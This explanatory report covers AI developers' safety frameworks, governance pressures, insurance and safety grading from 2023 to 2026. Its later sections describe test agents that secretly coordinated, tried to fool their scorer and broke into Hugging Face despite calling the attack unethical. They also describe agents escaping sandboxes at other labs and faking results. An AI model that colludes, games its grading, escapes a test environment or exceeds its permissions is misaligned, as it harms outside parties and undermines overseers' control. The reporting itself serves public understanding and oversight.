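The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls, paused some training, and continued the rest. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this satisfied the rule, because OpenAI wrote the controls and decided that they were adequate. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the revision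 as future work.

Some critics think OpenAI crossed the Critical threshold earlier. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible appeared to meet the Critical definition. It had worked independently for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It later named Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in, as its first Critical model. The disagreement may depend on whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target, and OpenAI was the one to decide that.

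### What the threshold changed for users

OpenAI had to guard against people who might misuse Astra and against Astra acting without permission. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement would not be enough alone, because an attacker who tried 20 tricks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also used separate software to detect misuse and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky.

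OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own by giving it the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placing tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can stop a task, although that reasoning was less informative than earlier models' reasoning. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

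OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The threshold delayed parts of the model's development and release, and limited who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers got those first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people doing defensive security work through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but tasks run through software connected directly to the model would stop.

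### The first frameworks

Developers had few shared practices to draw on when they wrote the first frameworks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 that asked experts about 50 things AGI companies might do. The researchers invited 92 people and 51 replied. They selected AI companies, universities and civil society organizations, chose people there with relevant publications or jobs, and added a few individuals from elsewhere. The sample was not random, and it represented people already working on AI safety and governance better than AI researchers in general.

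On average, 85 per cent of respondents supported each practice. Support reached 98 per cent for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, restricting how people use a model, and having outsiders audit it. Company staff supported the practices more strongly than academics did, with average scores of 1.54 and 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Practices that involved rival companies were less popular. Notifying other companies scored 0.4, the lowest of all, and scrutiny by other companies scored 0.7, though two respondents suggested that companies adopt a clause like OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival. The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had increased agreement. Respondents could support testing for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on which result should stop a release.

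Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Each level set out the safeguards required for a given degree of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

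OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework rated risks from low to critical, and OpenAI committed not to release a model whose risk remained above medium. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, where other companies promised to write frameworks too.

### Rules that their authors can change

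In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found lapses that Anthropic (2026) still lists. The policy required a round of tests every three months, and Anthropic had finished one round three days late. Some tests had not used basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The new version allowed six months between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

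Those changes may well have been sensible, since rushed tests can miss things. But a company that misses its own deadline and then extends it has little reason to fear missing the next one. A change in May 2025 raised a similar concern. Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had covered all insiders except those working for a hostile state. Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft mattered less to the dangers in question than misuse by large numbers of customers.

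OpenAI had relaxed its framework a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also stopped tracking political persuasion as a severe risk, leaving this to its ordinary usage rules. A critic's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and better on the risk that models misbehave inside the company. However, the review concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

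Some later changes have strengthened outside checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Changes to the company's safety policy also need approval from the board, which must first consult the trust. Anthropic publishes a log of the changes in each version, so critics can at least track them. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions in under three years.

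OpenAI also controls who assesses its models for catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in late July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

### Anthropic's new rule on pausing

Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances that depend on what competitors are doing.

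| Situation | Earlier rule if Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
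| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last situation may be the most common, because several companies are close together and differ in how careful they are. The first two rules also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, and the company admits that it will often know too little about its competitors.

A "highly capable" model is one that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic first defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, rather than in how productive researchers are. If AI tools doubled researchers' productivity just as the remaining problems became twice as hard, the pace of progress would stay the same, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It narrowed the definition again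 in July, in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives little cause to expect a sudden acceleration. But the same definition also determines when it must consider delaying a model and when it must get outside review of its risk reports, so narrowing the definition means those promises apply in fewer cases. The threshold is hard to measure. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective.

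Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaces the old rule with separate statements of what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced thieves. Anthropic itself promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and apply them to more uses. Readers can therefore see how far Anthropic's promises fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

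The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic lists other safety goals in a public roadmap that it describes as non-binding. One was to build an internal system at least as good at defeating its biological-weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic, which carried out the comparison itself, reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

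Anthropic has since clarified that it may pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed its next training run and the general release of new advanced models in November. The weaker rule has not stopped Anthropic from pausing, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to if it decides differently next time.

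### When a competitor goes ahead

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its requirements for a risk area if a competitor releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

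The last condition limits how far two companies could lower their safeguards in response to each other. If A and B both had this clause and B's safeguards were weaker, A could lower its own until they were just above B's. B could not then lower its safeguards, because A's would still be stronger. But if a third company with hardly any safeguards released a similar model, both could drop to just above its level. Each company would also have to compare its safeguards with a rival's, which it can seldom see in detail.

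In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

The companies argue that restraint by one developer can make the world less safe. Anthropic says that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

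Whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by staying in the race depends on how competition affects everyone's behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company would have a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it built a powerful model first, and a careless one 10 per cent. If the careful company stops, the careless one wins and the risk is 10 per cent. If it continues and has an even chance of winning, the average risk is 7 per cent, so continuing is safer. But its presence may make both companies rush. If rushing raised their risks to 8 and 14 per cent, the average would be 11 per cent, and stopping would be safer. Adding a competitor also usually increased the risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

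*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator thezvi, makes much the same objection to Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while competing at the frontier. Thezvi thinks the strategy encourages other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that good examples spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Thezvi accepts this, but points out that a company could set the same example from second place.

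The companies' argument is stronger against stopping indefinitely than against a short delay. A company that is months ahead can spend several weeks on safeguards without losing its lead. Even a company slightly behind can do so if it loses some sales but stays among the leading developers. Every company can also claim to be the careful one, and outsiders have few ways to check.

### Outside assessments

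The non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices already in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Common weaknesses included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear thresholds for pausing development.

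Like the study of the White House commitments, this one measures what companies wrote rather than what they did. Its scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

In 2026, Rost compared company commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, and rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six questions. He describes company commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six, though he assigned all the ratings himself and presents his findings as hypotheses for others to test. For accountability, he asked whether outsiders can see what the company does, whether it must justify itself to an independent body, and whether that body can impose consequences. OpenAI's framework clearly falls short on the last of these, because its Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leaders and no outsider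 can overrule them.

### A legal duty to have a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gave outsiders some power over companies' safety frameworks. GovAI notes that these frameworks were also a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain how they set thresholds, assess risks, choose safeguards, protect model weights and use outside assessors. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the Seoul commitments had no such penalty.

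The law leaves the main choices to the developer, including where to set each threshold and which safeguards are enough. It does not require a company to pause if a model crosses a threshold. A company can also change its framework, but if the change is significant it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its current framework but cannot stop it from adopting a weaker one. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, and a smaller share for the largest developers, which earn far more.

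OpenAI and Anthropic both address their legal duties in documents separate from their older voluntary policies. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary required under the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in separate documents, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

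OpenAI keeps the two documents separate partly because the law covers smaller disasters than its voluntary framework does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people. But because the documents are separate, the duty to follow a published framework probably applies to the legal document and not to every promise in the voluntary one. California may therefore have little power to enforce OpenAI's rule on halting development of a Critical model unless OpenAI includes that rule in its legal framework.

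## Pressure from employees, funders, insurers and campaigners, 2023 to 2026

People outside government have also tried to influence the choices that California's law leaves to developers. Campaigners asked companies to stop, employees threatened to leave, and donors, investors and insurers could offer or withhold money. They changed some companies' contracts and governance, but there is little sign they slowed development.

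### Three public letters

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

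No leading developer agreed. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter and did not promise to wait six months.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, probably because it contained no specific requests of them. Britain announced its AI safety summit eight days later. The prime minister had met the three executives before the statement appeared, so it is hard to know how much difference the statement made.

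In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. Signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of machine learning, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. No leading developer stopped its work in response.

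By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. The 2023 letter had also asked for a verifiable pause by everyone. The companies had not said what should start or end a pause, and none had offered to pause first.

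### OpenAI's staff against its board

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI had given the board this power so that directors could put the company's mission ahead of profit.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

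A law firm that investigated the dispute for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development, so the dispute was not a clear test of whether a board could stop dangerous work. But it did show that employees could defeat a board with full legal authority, because the company was worth little without them. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI's staff used their leverage to protect their chief executive from the board, whereas Google's staff had used theirs in 2018 to restrain their managers over Project Maven.

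### The right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

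Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
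- let employees discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not punish employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had changed its exit terms before the letter appeared, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage deserve more credit for the change than the letter does. None of the leading companies publicly adopted all four requests. California's SB 53 later protected some employees who report catastrophic risks and required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees used an open letter again in 2026, in the campaign to slow frontier development.

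Contracts can still discourage criticism. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Shares can also discourage criticism, even without a threat to cancel them, because employees who damage the company's reputation may reduce the value of their own shares. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction, pledged to donate his equity. The pledge removes his financial reason to keep quiet, but most employees are unlikely to do the same.

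### Donors and shareholders

Open Philanthropy gained unusually direct influence over a developer in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which no longer needed charitable grants the size of Open Philanthropy's.

Donors have since paid mainly for safety research and outside scrutiny. In 2024, for example, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator in this position depends on donors for salaries and on developers for access to models, and either group could withdraw its support.

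Some of the donors also have a stake in the companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company listed its shares in late 2026. If safety organizations receive much of that money, their budgets will depend partly on the share price of a company they are supposed to scrutinise. They might still scrutinise it rigorously, but funding from elsewhere would make their independence easier to trust.

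Shareholders can propose resolutions at listed companies. In February 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5 per cent of the vote. Such proposals are usually advisory, and founders can often defeat them alone, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, where he controls about 61 per cent of the votes.

### The bargaining over OpenAI's structure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit would receive shares but give up control. Former employees, Hinton and several legal scholars asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. A separate coalition of more than 50 Californian charities wanted their state to protect the non-profit's assets.

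The attorneys general could go to court because OpenAI's non-profit was registered in Delaware and held charitable assets in California. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control, a decision it credited to discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the two offices secured further terms.

| Term | Who pressed for it publicly | Outcome |
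|---|---|---|
| The non-profit keeps control | Campaigners first, then the attorneys general | The non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' profits remain capped | Campaigners | OpenAI removed the caps, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares |
| The non-profit has a separate board | Campaigners | The two boards overlap almost completely |
| Directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters | Attorneys general | OpenAI agreed |
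| The non-profit's safety committee can stop a release | Attorneys general | OpenAI agreed |
| Delaware receives advance notice of major governance changes | Delaware's attorney general | OpenAI agreed |

The attorneys general negotiated in private, so campaigners may have suggested some of the safety terms too. Campaigners raised the question of control, but they had more success where officials with legal power took up their demands. The method also depends on OpenAI's origins as a charity, so it would not work against Google or Meta.

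In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was backing these groups. Encode denied that he funded it, and critics called the subpoenas intimidation. Answering a subpoena may be expensive for a small organization even if it has nothing to hide.

### How insurance could make developers careful

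An insurer can inspect a company, charge it less for being careful or refuse to cover it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer would need a premium of at least $20 million a year to cover the expected loss. If a $5 million safety measure halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $10 million, and the developer saves $5 million overall.

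But if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has adopted the measure, the premium is the same either way and the developer saves $5 million by skipping it. Insurance then creates moral hazard, as membership of Responsible Care could.

An uninsured developer would also gain from the measure if it understood the risk and expected to pay for the damage. Trout therefore argues that insurance reduces harm only where something distorts a company's decisions. In AI, he points to overconfident founders, the race for customers, and safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it. He thinks the largest developers could afford damages of around $20 billion.

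Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes, which companies are especially likely to neglect. Studies of pollution insurance provide some support for this. Companies seem to have become more careful when insured against disasters such as oil spills, but sometimes less careful when insured against small, frequent pollution.

He thinks insurance would work best for AI under the following conditions:

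- A law requires a few frontier developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes, with a limit of roughly $2 billion or more each.
- Insurers cannot exclude the dangers they usually avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.
- A specialist provides the cover, ideally a mutual insurer owned by the developers, like the one nuclear companies formed.
- Developers cannot use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

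The insurer would be private, but the scheme would need legislation. Trout expects few insurers to offer more than $500 million of such cover voluntarily, and suggests that governments threaten to make them provide it jointly. He thinks a weaker law requiring $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm would achieve little. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, although it did not fund his research.

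### What insurers cover

Large developers hold ordinary liability and cyber insurance, but claims could exceed the policies' limits, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, 2.5 per cent of Trout's proposed minimum. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

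Before listing its shares, Anthropic similarly warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning from the company's registration statement.

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. That figure overstates the change so far, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. AIG, which asked for permission to exclude AI, told regulators it had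 no immediate plans to do so.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They are more worried that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, because they normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

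*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) suggests that insurers' retreat from covering AI could still improve safety, because businesses left to pay for their own losses may demand more reliable AI. This is plausible for errors that hurt a paying customer, such as a chatbot inventing a discount. That demand is less likely to help with disasters that mostly harm other people.

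David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, proposed using the insurance that protects executives from personal liability. An insurer might refuse to pay a claim over a safety problem that someone inside the company had already reported under the industry's new voluntary agreement. This would give executives a personal reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage reports.

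### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute first published its AI Safety Index in December 2024 and released the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff use public documents and a survey of the companies it assesses to gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. These areas range from the harm a company's models already cause to what the institute calls existential safety, meaning the company's plans for controlling much more capable AI.

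Seven experts grade each company in each area and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. OpenAI averaged 2.28 points and received a C, because a C+ requires 2.3.

| Company | Overall grade, late 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Points, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
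|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions received lower grades in 2026, and only Meta's grade rose. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the change. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier commitments to pause.

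eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that a customer cannot learn from the grades how safe a particular model is in use. Disclosure also raises a company's grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places, although this may be because careful companies are more willing to answer.

The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the panel includes the president of Encode. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led an early investment round in Anthropic, the highest-ranked company. The institute limits these conflicts by leaving the grading to outside experts. However, it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

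There is no good public evidence that a company changed its safety practices because of the Index. Meta published a more detailed framework before its grade rose, but the Future of Life Institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. The Index has had a clearer effect on disclosure, because the survey covers information that companies do not always publish, such as outside testing and internal use of new models. Five companies responded in 2026, the same number that Fortune (2025) reported for the previous edition.

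### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

American employees, insurers and attorneys general have little influence over Chinese developers, but the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, who agree on recommendations for governments and companies. The scientists met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

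Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, attended the Beijing meeting, which produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement, addressed mainly to governments, listed things no AI system should do, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its developers.

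IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice, recommended that developers demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. An international body could later agree on ways to verify this, and countries could refuse market access to developers that did not comply. According to NetEase, more than 20 experts signed the Shanghai statement, which called for safety tests before release, including third-party tests.

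Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash helped prepare the way for several treaties, including the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, but governments had to negotiate and sign them. The AI dialogues have not yet led to a treaty, but they have shown that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on which dangers matter. This weakens the claim that the other side would never discuss restraint.

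Agreement among scientists has not been enough to change what companies do. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and two months later his company promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute could still find no published framework from the company, now called Z.ai.

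## The call to slow down together, July to November 2026

Campaigners had been asking AI companies to slow down since 2023. In the summer of 2026, many of the companies' own employees and some of their executives began asking for a way to slow down together. They called this pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. The requests came after AI agents had broken into the computers of organizations that had nothing to do with the agents' tests.

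### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. By 13 July these agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

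Many of these agents were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently because records of other test runs there might reveal how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, the agents called the attack out of bounds and unethical, but also gave reasons for helping the others. Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

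Hugging Face contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he did not think OpenAI had acted maliciously.

OpenAI had some warning before the incident. Its technical report lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents communicated in ways the company had not expected, and in early July, agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

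Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Greenblatt later said this analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the main finding. One of the investigators, writing personally on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

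### Incidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Like OpenAI's agents, they had reached the internet from environments Anthropic thought it had sealed off. METR began to investigate those incidents too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Meta and Google later made disclosures of their own.

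On 4 August OpenAI (2026) added that two outside companies had seen its models go beyond the intended boundaries during testing. Outside testers can cause accidents as well as prevent them, which matters for any scheme that relies on outside testing.

METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These figures cover different kinds of event, and OpenAI can contest Bonta's allegation in court, but together they suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated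 accident.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, called on the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories worried mainly that companies might soon automate AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress.

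The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it. All the signatories were employees of leading AI companies. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

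The employees asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, a more modest request than the immediate six-month halt that campaigners had sought in 2023. They did not say when a slowdown would become necessary, and they did not threaten to stop working, whereas Google's employees had in effect made that threat over Project Maven. People who wanted an immediate slowdown could therefore sign alongside people who hoped never to need one.

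The signatories' employers soon disagreed in public. Zhao had signed, but in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The companies also disagreed about open weights. Days before *Pacing the Frontier*, other leading companies had signed a letter supporting open models, but Anthropic had not. Amodei said Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models, but warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. This dispute affects pacing because a developer that has paused training cannot stop others from improving weights it has already published.

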